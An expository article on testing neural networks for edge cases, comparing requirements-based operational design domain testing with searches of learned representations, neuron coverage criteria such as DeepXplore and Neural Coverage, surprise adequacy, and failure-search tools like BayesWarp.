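# Finding a neural network's edge cases by searching what it has learned

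## Why requirements miss some failures of a trained network

An edge case is a rare or unusual input on which a system may fail. Engineers who test conventional software look for edge cases by working from requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do and under which conditions. This is harder with a neural network because nobody writes down the rule that the finished network applies. Instead, a training procedure works through examples and adjusts a very large number of values in the network until its outputs mostly match the desired ones. The network's failures can therefore depend on distinctions that it learned in training and that no requirement mentions, and an input that looks ordinary to people may be an edge case for the network. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to find such failures by searching the numbers inside networks, first in image classifiers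 and more recently in language models. Such a search would supplement testing based on requirements.

### Testing from a written description

For a system that works in the physical world, the central document describes its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its designers built it for. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the car industry's definition, which comes from a standard of the engineering society SAE International. The definition covers environment, geography, time of day, and traffic and road features that must be present or absent.

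An ODD can be quite small. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, describes a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image, the rotation of the piece (from −30° to +30°) and its shift within the picture (up to 5 millimetres). A tester can derive cases from these limits almost mechanically, such as a weld at −30°, at 0° and at +30°, each centred and then 5 millimetres off, in dim and in bright light. The tester can also use a few inputs just beyond the limits to check whether the system rejects what it should not handle.

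*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers define the operating conditions for learned components in aircraft. Operators and other stakeholders state their needs, and engineers turn these into requirements with parameters and ranges, then assign each part of the aircraft its own portion of the resulting domain. In the paper's example, a learned component that works only during takeoff gets a region with Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The paper uses "edge case" more narrowly than most, for a point at which exactly one parameter is at its limit, and places corner cases at the vertices of the region. The component must behave correctly at both. Software engineers have long tested at boundaries, which is sensible because mistakes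 about a range tend to occur at its ends.

The takeoff example contains such a mistake. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so either the designers meant to exclude them or a requirement is missing, and a missing requirement would be discovered only in operation. Boundary tests come close to this kind of error, but they don't help when a whole parameter is missing. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that falls inside every listed range but that engineers would have placed outside the domain if they had described it with at least one more parameter. Nobody can identify such data in advance, because recognising it requires the missing parameter.

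### Ten attributes and an eleventh

Suppose that engineers describe a pedestrian detector's operational design domain (ODD) by ten attributes, such as time of day, rain, fog, street lighting and the pedestrian's distance, each with three levels. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Combinatorial testing would reduce the number of tests needed, but suppose that the engineers test every combination and the detector passes them all. The tests would still miss a failure on pedestrians in a certain kind of clothing if the test dummy always wore the same outfit of a different kind. Adding clothing as an eleventh attribute with three levels would raise the count to 177,147, which a simulator might well manage, but somebody would have to think of clothing first.

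Something close to this has happened. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that rates cars, tests automatic emergency braking with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). Kidd and Spivey (2024) varied the clothing in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin that crossed the road at night, dressed in black, in white, in a reflective jacket or in black with reflective strips along the limbs and joints. The Honda hit it in 84% of trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down at all when the mannequin wore the reflective strips, which are meant to make people visible. Yet the Honda had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in the institute's night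 test.

Kidd and Spivey's study shows that the outcome depended on an attribute outside the standard test, and that a person can sometimes guess the eleventh attribute without looking inside the system. It does not show that a network had learned a harmful distinction, because the researchers tested whole cars from the outside and leave open whether weak sensors or brittle detection algorithms were to blame.

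Testing on real streets reduces the problem, because clothing varies there without anyone planning it. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, recommend recording data under varied real conditions to pick up details that nobody specified. The failure can then occur in a test, but only as often as the attribute does. If one pedestrian in a thousand wears the critical clothing, about 59 of 59,049 street tests will include it, and even if the detector fails on all of them, its accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. The table of results also has no column for clothing, so it doesn't show what those 59 failures have in common. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) criticize machine learning tests in general for reporting average accuracy, because a system that is right 99% of the time may have severe weaknesses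 in the remaining 1%.

Writing longer lists helps only up to a point. A description of a single intersection can include lanes, signs and traffic, then the light and the weather, then the colour and texture of every object. Before the description reaches individual pixels, the number of combinations becomes practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an operational design domain (ODD) has to remain a coarse description and that nobody can determine the full set of relevant properties. They add a reason specific to neural networks: a network learns during training which features to extract from an image, and its designers mostly do not choose them.

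### Representations, embeddings and CLIP

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. It multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, e.g. one that replaces negative sums with zero. Together, a layer's activations for one input form the network's representation of that input. A list of *n* numbers specifies a point in a space with *n* axes, so every input corresponds to a point in the layer's latent space ("latent" because the activations appear in neither the input nor the output).

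Take an invented pedestrian detector whose last layer before the output has only two neurons. The activation *a* of one neuron rises when the picture contains an upright shape. The activation *b* of the other rises with the contrast between a person's legs and the road. The network computes a score

*s* = 2*a* + *b* − 2

and outputs "pedestrian" whenever *s* is above zero. A woman in light jeans lands at the point (0.9, 0.5), her score is 0.3, and the output is correct. A man whose trousers match the asphalt lands at (0.9, 0.1). His score is −0.1, and the detector misses him. The line 2*a* + *b* = 2 cuts the plane in two, and the pictures of people that fall on its wrong side form a failure region, a set of related inputs on which the model fails much more often than it does on average.

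Contrast between legs and road will not appear in a list of weather conditions and road types. A tester who varies the rain and the light moves the point around in the plane without knowing where it is, while someone who can read *a* and *b* can go straight to the pictures near the line. Real networks are harder to read, because a layer may have thousands of unlabelled neurons. A meaningful quantity also need not correspond to a single neuron, since any direction in the space can serve as a latent dimension, including the diagonal along which *a* and *b* rise together.

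When people use such a vector mainly for comparing inputs, they call it an embedding. A model may assign embeddings to images, to sentences or to tokens (the words and fragments of words in which language models process text), and inputs that the model treats as alike get vectors that lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

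cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the woman and the man above, it is 0.86 / (1.03 × 0.91), or about 0.92, which is high for two pictures on which the detector gives opposite answers. The measure also ignores length, so the point (0.45, 0.25) has a similarity of exactly 1 with the woman's, even though its score is −0.85. Closeness in an embedding space is therefore only a clue about how a model will behave.

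CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a widely used source of embeddings. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that output vectors of equal length (512 numbers in a common version). OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of *N* images with their captions and computes the cosine similarity of all *N*² image-caption pairs. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the mismatched pairs. CLIP can then classify images without further training. For example, a user can embed an image and the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then pick the caption with the higher similarity to the image. Training rewards only distinctions that help match images with captions, so the vectors may barely reflect differences that captions seldom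 mention.

### The domain on paper and the domain the network learned

If networks have dimensions of their own, perhaps safety engineers should study them. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue for this in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a short position paper from the University of York. They accept an operational design domain (ODD) as a guide for designing a network, but object to relying on it later for verification. People describe the domain in terms of roads, weather and other road users, whereas the domain in which a trained network works reliably depends on arrays of numbers, and the two may differ. Tighter definitions, more test cases and more training data will, in their words, at best "plug a few more holes", and may give engineers false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network, find the gaps in its actual domain and design safeguards around them.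 They would train the network further only where a gap is dangerous and no better remedy exists.

Their first example is a photograph of street art on a building, in which the object detector YOLOv5 identified a bus. Their second is the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck her as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

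The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data. Uber had restricted its tests in the area to premapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, but had not restricted testing in the dark. The car was on its route, on a dry road with street lighting, at just under 45 mph, so it was within its domain as far as these conditions went. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. The label then switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" before changing to "bicycle", then to "other", and 1.2 seconds before impact back to "bicycle". The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software dropped her tracking history, so it could not work out where she was heading.

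This supports Ryan and McDermid only in part. The unstable labels are the kind of failure they have in mind, but dropping the tracking history and delaying any emergency braking by one second were ordinary design decisions. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, and Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That is a missing requirement, and a reviewer with a good list of road users could have caught it without examining the network. The agency also pointed to the safety driver, who was streaming a television show, and to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

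Clearer evidence of a gap between the operational design domain (ODD) and what a network has learned comes from aviation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) first distinguishes three cases, using a traffic-sign detector for European cars as an example. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never learn the sign from the few training images that show it. The model may also fail to learn a third sign because of the training settings the developers chose. In the last two cases, the ODD correctly covers the sign, but the network has not learned it.

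Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small version of YOLOv5 to find the runway in synthetic images of landings. Their ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside an approach cone, which is defined by limits on values such as distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (10° either way). The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images of runways it had not seen before. A monitor that compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone would have stopped the errors on 4.6% of the images. On the other 15.6%, about three quarters of the failures, the detector failed even though the aircraft was inside the cone. These figures need some allowance because the monitor could not check the ODD's other conditions and the scoring was strict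 (a predicted box counted only if its overlap with the true one made up at least 70% of their combined area). Even so, staying within the listed ranges was a poor guide to whether the output would be right.

Ryan and McDermid leave open how to interrogate a network to determine its actual domain, how engineers can use the answer to choose monitoring and safeguards, and how the process can keep pace with frequent retraining, when each new version may have gaps in different places. They expect particular difficulty in translating the network's internal quantities into a description of the real world that a safety analyst can use. They offer no method and write that they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

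### What speaks for requirements

A safety engineer has good reasons to be wary of this programme, the first of which is traceability. Before anyone deploys a safety-critical system, its developers usually have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, analysts start from the hazards, derive requirements for the whole system and from these the requirements for each learned component, and have independent testers check the result. An outsider can therefore trace the reason for every test back to a possible accident. A direction in a latent space is not derived from a hazard in this way. Dario and colleagues are otherwise open to monitoring a network's internals, but they call rules about neuron values "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective".

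Regulators also need something they can check. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that the operational design domain (ODD) has become a key instrument in several regulatory frameworks, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the concept to any learned component of an aircraft. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), setting a performance requirement for a learned component requires a validated ODD from which to sample the data. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends the idea beyond vehicles, proposing ODDs for general systems such as multimodal models, which process text together with images or sound.

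A search for failures does not by itself show how often they occur, which also matters. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on the opposite mix, and 90.7% at the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4. A single misclassified picture therefore proves little, and the customer may be satisfied if errors occur once in 10,000 cases. To account for frequency, Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to a written operational design domain. Engineers specify how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, and algorithms fill in the rest of the probability distribution. Engineers can then draw representative tests from the distribution and calculate how many they need for a given quality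 target. The same document can serve as a requirements specification between customer and developer.

The most basic objection is that a failure exists only relative to some intended function. A European car's inability to read a Chinese sign is not a fault. Abrecht and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop for another sign that also orders them to stop. The label is wrong, but the car stops and no hazard results. Without a statement of purpose, engineers cannot rank the odd behaviours they find inside a network by importance. The standards also allow for scenarios that engineers have not thought of. ISO 21448, the main standard for hazards that arise in vehicles without any fault, requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field.

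These are strong arguments, and they rule out reading Ryan and McDermid as saying that interrogation could replace requirements. But they do not show that any given list of attributes is complete. A standard can require an argument about unknown scenarios without being able to specify them. Probabilities do not show completeness either, because a distribution over ten attributes assigns no probability to the levels of an eleventh.

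Some researchers have tried to take the ODD out of the experts' hands and derive it from recorded data. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, each recorded situation is a point in a space of parameters such as speed and altitude. Around every point *i* they place a bell-shaped function α*ᵢ*, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They then combine the functions into one degree of membership for any situation *x*:

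α(*x*) = 1 − ∏*ᵢ* (1 − α*ᵢ*(*x*))

If two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A situation belongs to the ODD when α(*x*) reaches a threshold. If the region includes situations known to lie outside the ODD, the method shrinks the bells that cause the overlap. This captures dependencies that are hard for experts to write down, such as the one between weather and landing speed. The method describes the domain's shape better, but still only in terms of the parameters that someone chose to record. The region also shows where the system has operated, not where the network gives correct outputs.

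### What a search needs

To look for failures along learned dimensions, an engineer needs coordinates to search in, a way to turn those coordinates into inputs, and a way to tell whether an output is wrong, called an oracle.

In the toy detector, the coordinates are *a* and *b*. Knowing that trouble lies near (0.9, 0.1) does not yet produce a picture. A tester can search a collection of photographs for ones whose activations fall near that point, or alter an existing photograph in small steps until its activations arrive there. Another option is to use a generative model, which turns points of its own latent space into images (such models can also draw test images from written requirements). The result should be a valid input, one that people still recognise as belonging to the task and to its stated label. Many points in a latent space correspond to no picture anyone would ever take, and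 a failure there is of little interest.

The oracle, which determines whether an output is correct, is often the hardest part of a test to provide. Photographs from a dataset usually come with labels, but a newly made image has none, so the tester must rely on a person, a second model or a rule. Wiesbrock notes that a common solution is metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks how two outputs relate instead of checking either one against the truth. If the network detects a pedestrian in a picture but not in a slightly darker copy, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. This check takes almost no effort to apply, but it cannot catch an error that both outputs share. It also depends on a requirement, since somebody has to decide that darkness should make no difference.

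Coordinates can come from the model under test or from the latent space of a second, auxiliary model. The tested model's own activations determine its output. The toy detector's output, for example, depends only on *a* and *b*, so every failure has a location in that plane. But using these activations requires access to the network's internals, and the map may be out of date after the next round of training. An auxiliary model such as CLIP works even when the tested model is closed. An engineer can embed all the test pictures with CLIP, mark the ones the detector got wrong and check whether they cluster. Because CLIP also embeds text, it may even suggest a caption for the cluster. But the search then depends on the distinctions CLIP learned. If CLIP gives nearly the same vector to a man in light jeans and a man in asphalt-grey trousers, the missed pedestrians will be scattered among the detected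 ones instead of forming a cluster.

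## Neuron coverage as a guide to testing

Programmers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes, as a rough measure of what their tests leave out. This number is almost useless for a neural network, because the code does the same multiplications and additions for every input, and the network's learned behaviour is in its weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, which was enough to execute all of the code every time. They therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines. Theirs was the first well-known attempt to use a network's internals to guide testing.

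### Counting neurons

The neuron coverage of a test set *T* is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test:

NCov(*T*) = |{*n* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

Here *N* is the set of all neurons, and out(*n*, *x*) is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*. (The formula in the paper has "for all" where this one has "for some", but the paper's experiments use "at least one input".) Take an invented network with four neurons and three test inputs:

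| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Input B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Input C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, input A activates neurons 1 and 3, input B activates only neuron 1, and input C activates neuron 2. Three of the four neurons have exceeded the threshold at least once, so coverage is 75%. Input B adds no coverage because input A already activates neuron 1. A tester using this measure would next look for an input that drives neuron 4 above 0.5. The result depends heavily on the threshold. The same three inputs give 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and only 25% at 0.75.

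In the real networks, the ten random inputs that executed all the code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75, leaving most neurons for a search to target.

### How DeepXplore works

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task, because it uses their disagreement as its oracle. If two networks see a car and a third sees a face, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to label the picture to know it. The search starts from a seed, an input that all the networks assign to the same class *c*. The program picks one network *j* at random and alters the input so as to increase

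Σ*ₖ*≠*ⱼ* *Fₖ*(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *Fⱼ*(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *fₙ*(*x*)

*Fₖ*(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, and *fₙ*(*x*) is the activation of a neuron *n* that no test has activated so far. The sum rewards inputs that the other networks still put in class *c*, the middle term rewards inputs that network *j* does not, and the last term rewards new coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. DeepXplore holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of training. It computes how the objective would respond to a change in each pixel, moves the picture a small step in the direction that most increases the objective, and repeats until network *j* classifies the picture differently from the rest.

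Such a search would soon produce noise if it could change any pixel, so Pei and colleagues restricted it. In most of their image experiments, it could only make the whole picture lighter or darker. In others, it could cover part of the picture with a rectangle or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. With Android apps, it could only add entries to the manifest (the file that declares an app's permissions and components), which left the app's code intact.

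They tested three networks for each of five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. From 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network that produced a disagreement, at an average of about one a second on a laptop. In the best-known example, a steering network correctly turned left in one picture, but turned right and into the guardrail in a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues also added 100 of the generated images to the training data of three small digit classifiers, with labels decided by a majority vote of the networks. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. (An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly, usually by following the gradient, to make a network misclassify it.)

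Most of these results concern the whole method, but one smaller experiment isolates the effect of coverage. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. They considered this worthwhile because the inputs became more diverse, which they measured by the average pixel distance between a generated image and its seed. But the search could change only brightness in this experiment, so a greater distance mostly means a darker or lighter image.

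Like metamorphic testing, the method cannot notice an error that all the outputs share.

### Finer measures

A single threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's activation. In 2018, Lei Ma and colleagues proposed several finer criteria, which *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes and compares. To measure k-multisection coverage, a tester records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides this range into *k* sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If every neuron in the table above had a range from 0 to 1 and *k* were 2, the three inputs would reach both halves for neurons 1, 2 and 3 but only the lower half for neuron 4, covering seven of eight sections, or 87.5%. Boundary coverage counts activations that fall outside the range seen in training.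 Top-k coverage counts the neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer. Several test generators try to increase such coverage. According to *RobOT* (2021), DeepHunter mutates randomly selected seeds, and ADAPT combines several adaptive strategies.

Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, takes a different approach and scores how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. In the distance-based version, a tester takes the activations α(*x*) in one layer and finds the closest training example *xₐ* of the class that the network predicted. The tester then finds the example *x_b* of any other class that lies closest to *xₐ*, and computes

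DSA(*x*) = ‖α(*x*) − α(*xₐ*)‖ / ‖α(*xₐ*) − α(*x_b*)‖

If *x* is 2 units from *xₐ*, and *xₐ* is 4 units from *x_b*, the score is 0.5. If *x* is 6 units away, the score is 1.5, and the prediction is somewhat suspect because the input is farther from its predicted class than that class is from a neighbouring one. A second version estimates how densely the training examples of the predicted class fill the space around *x*. To turn the scores into a coverage measure, the tester sets a lower and an upper bound, divides the interval between them into sections and counts the sections that the test set reaches.

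Researchers have since applied the idea of coverage beyond neurons, including to the latent space of image generators and the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

All of these measures are useful only if a test set with higher coverage is a better test set. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined this by raising coverage on purpose. They started from two standard attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent, which look for a small change δ that makes a network err on the input *x* + δ. To the attack's objective, which it minimises, they added a regularizer, a penalty for activations that are unevenly spread within a layer:

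λ · Σ*ₗ* div(out*ₗ*(*x* + δ), *U*)

Here out*ₗ* stands for the activations of layer *l*, *U* is a uniform distribution, and div is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising the penalty pulls the activations towards their average, so inactive neurons become active and coverage rises. At a threshold of 0.2, average coverage was 17% higher than with the original images.

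Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, of which four classify handwritten digits, two classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and two steer a car. They then correlated coverage with three properties of the suites. The first was defects found, measured as the share of images on which the attack succeeded. The second was naturalness, measured by two automatic scores for the realism of images. The third was balance, which ranges from 0 if the network predicts the same class for every image to 1 if it predicts all classes equally often. Across the different networks, attacks and thresholds, this gave 64 correlations for each property.

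| Property of the test suite | Strongly positive correlation with coverage (0.7 or more) | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The loss of balance occurs because some digits activate more neurons than others. The digit 8 had the highest coverage to begin with, so the search activated more neurons by making images look a little like an 8. When Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the altered images as 8.

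The result for defects should be read more cautiously. The attack succeeded on 65% of images without the penalty, 53% with a weight of 1 and 35% with a weight of 100,000. Some decline is expected, because an optimiser that must also even out the activations has less freedom to look for errors, so the study doesn't prove that high coverage is itself harmful. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they report correlations and do not call the measure useless. But they also examined images from DeepXplore and DeepTest, a related tool for driving networks, and found no strong link between coverage and defects there either. Many of the driving scenes had become completely white while keeping their original steering labels, so they were no longer valid inputs.

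*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) had already suggested that the early tools found so many errors because they searched for errors directly. Adversarial examples turn up almost everywhere in the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, while natural images are sparse. A search that pushes towards misclassification will therefore find failures whether or not it also counts neurons. DeepXplore's own comparison fits this account, since the tool found more disagreements when the coverage term was switched off.

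Enlarging a test set can also raise coverage, which confused some early evaluations. Researchers added adversarial images to a test set, saw coverage rise and concluded that the measure responds to errors. Yan and colleagues repeated this with a digit classifier and k-multisection coverage. A set of 5,000 ordinary images covered 61.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 68.77%.

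They then ran a larger comparison that removed the effect of test set size. For each of ten combinations of network and dataset, covering images, speech and text, they assembled 500 test sets of 800 inputs each. The share of inputs that caused an error varied from zero to 70% across the sets. On the six image classifiers, the correlation between this share and plain neuron coverage ranged from −0.64 to 0.40, depending on the classifier and the attack. K-multisection coverage did worse, with correlations below −0.9 in many cases, because the failing inputs were concentrated in a few sections near the ends of each neuron's range.

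However, Yan and colleagues judged neuron coverage more favourably than earlier studies had, for two reasons. First, it correlates with the number of classes in a test set, with coefficients between 0.65 and 1.0. This agrees with an observation in *DeepXplore* that two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared only 46. The correlation with class count is of limited use, since a tester with labelled images can simply count the classes. Second, when Yan and colleagues restricted test sets to a tenth of the classes, both the finer and the plainer neuron measures also began to correlate with errors. They therefore recommend using these measures to guide a search that starts from a few classes at a time.

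The other reason is surprise coverage, which did much better. Its density-based version correlated with the share of errors at 0.94 or above on three of the six image classifiers, though at only 0.18 to 0.58 on a fourth. The distance-based version usually correlated strongly too, but its correlation was negative on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Most of the failing inputs were adversarial, however, so a measure of distance from the training data may have responded to traces of the attacks. In that case, the figures are weaker evidence about ordinary photographs that a network gets wrong. The results also weakened steadily as Yan and colleagues lowered the upper bound on surprise, which testers use to discard irrelevant inputs, and there is no rule for setting that bound.

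*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated another group's finding that coverage-driven methods are worse than gradient-based attacks at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust. But retraining a network on the images from gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, even when those methods could use only differentiable transformations, which a gradient can follow. The two kinds of search therefore seem to find different failures, so coverage-driven methods may still be worth running.

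### Neural Coverage and its critics

A natural reply to the negative results was that neuron coverage was too crude and a better criterion would succeed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021; published at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023) lists eight requirements for such a criterion. For example, it should use exact activations instead of a threshold, account for how neurons vary together, and have no settings for the tester to choose. The paper finds that none of the earlier criteria it rates meets all eight requirements, and it proposes one that does, Neural Coverage (NLC).

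NLC measures how widely the activations spread. For a single neuron this is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For two neurons it is the covariance, which is large and positive if they rise and fall together. For a layer *l* with *m* neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all these numbers:

NLC*ₗ* = (1/*m*²) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |cov(*i*, *j*)|

The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. In the original experiments NLC outperformed the older criteria.

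Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that the result is not a coverage criterion. Coverage should be monotonic, meaning that adding a test can never lower it, because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised. But variance can fall when tests are added. If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

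NLC's inventors had noticed this, so they update the score only when it increases. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the score is 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then, with all four tests, to 62.5. Kim and colleagues tested this in practice by shuffling the same standard test images 20 times and recomputing NLC for three networks. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below on the larger dataset ImageNet.

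They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the sum reflects almost nothing of the other layers. And because NLC has no upper limit, developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. A threshold is crude, but it avoids all three difficulties: a covered neuron stays covered, the order of tests does not matter, and the maximum is 100%. It is not yet known whether a criterion can use exact activations and keep these properties. Kim and colleagues think that measures of volume might do so, but would require a lot of computation.

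Their remaining criticism concerns the evidence for NLC. The 2021 paper judged criteria partly by whether they ranked test sets in an order that its authors considered correct. For instance, an ordinary test set was expected to score higher than a set of slightly perturbed images that the network still classified as before. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of set on 101 mutants, which are copies of a network into which a tool has inserted typical programming or training mistakes. The ordinary images exposed 44 mutants and the perturbed ones 46. This difference is too small to show that perturbed images are better, but it undermines an evaluation that assumes they are worse. Kim and Yoo, two of the critics, had invented surprise adequacy, a rival measure, so they are not neutral. But they apply the same standard to their own work, noting that a raw surprise score is unbounded and becomes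 a coverage criterion only when testers divide it into sections. They also accept that a separate NLC experiment, on guiding test generation, was properly designed.

### Searching for failures directly

If Li and colleagues were right that the pursuit of errors did the work, a tool could drop coverage and put all its effort into that pursuit. BayesWarp, which Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, present, does so. It first computes a saliency map, an estimate of how much each pixel influences the network's decision, and draws boxes around the most influential areas. All changes stay inside these boxes. BayesWarp then lays a coarse grid over the area and looks for changes to the grid cells that raise

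λ · Conf(target class) − (1 − λ) · Conf(original class)

Conf is the network's confidence in a class, and λ is the target class's share of the combined confidence in the original and target classes. If the original class has a confidence of 0.9 and the target 0.1, λ is 0.1. At first λ is small, so the search concentrates on lowering confidence in the original class. As the target's confidence grows, the search puts more weight on raising it. To avoid wasting attempts, BayesWarp fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model gives an expected score and an uncertainty for each candidate change, and BayesWarp tries the candidate with the highest sum of the two, so it tries unexplored changes as well as promising ones. After a fixed number of attempts it moves on to another target class, so that it doesn't keep finding the same mistake.

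Duan and colleagues compared three versions of BayesWarp with ADAPT and two other tools that use neuron activations to guide their search, SUNTest and NSGen. Every tool could make up to 10,000 changes to each of 100 images that the network had classified correctly. The table shows the results for two of the six networks.

| Network | Tool | Failures found | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | ADAPT | 1,544 | 73.8% |
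| LeNet-5 (digits) | BayesWarp | 2,552–3,829 | 59.5–62.4% |
| ResNet50 (photographs) | ADAPT | 2,843 | 37.9% |
| ResNet50 (photographs) | NSGen | about 4,392 | 40.8% |
| ResNet50 (photographs) | BayesWarp | 5,115–6,236 | 29.7–31.6% |

BayesWarp found more failures and had lower neuron coverage on all six networks. The margin in failures was narrow on VGG16, a classifier for CIFAR-10, where the weakest version of BayesWarp found 4,216 and NSGen found about 4,123. Some baselines also ran only on the combinations of network and dataset they were designed for. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that plain coverage predicts how many failures a search will find. BayesWarp did score higher on "critical" neuron coverage, which counts only neurons with a large influence on the decision. Duan and colleagues point out that this measure relies on gradients much as their saliency maps do, so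 it may favour their tool.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. On ResNet50, the saliency-based version found 5,604 failures. It found 2,914 when it could alter the whole picture, and only 280 when it chose its changes at random inside the boxes. Most of the success therefore comes from the guided search for a wrong answer, as Li and colleagues had suspected of the earlier tools.

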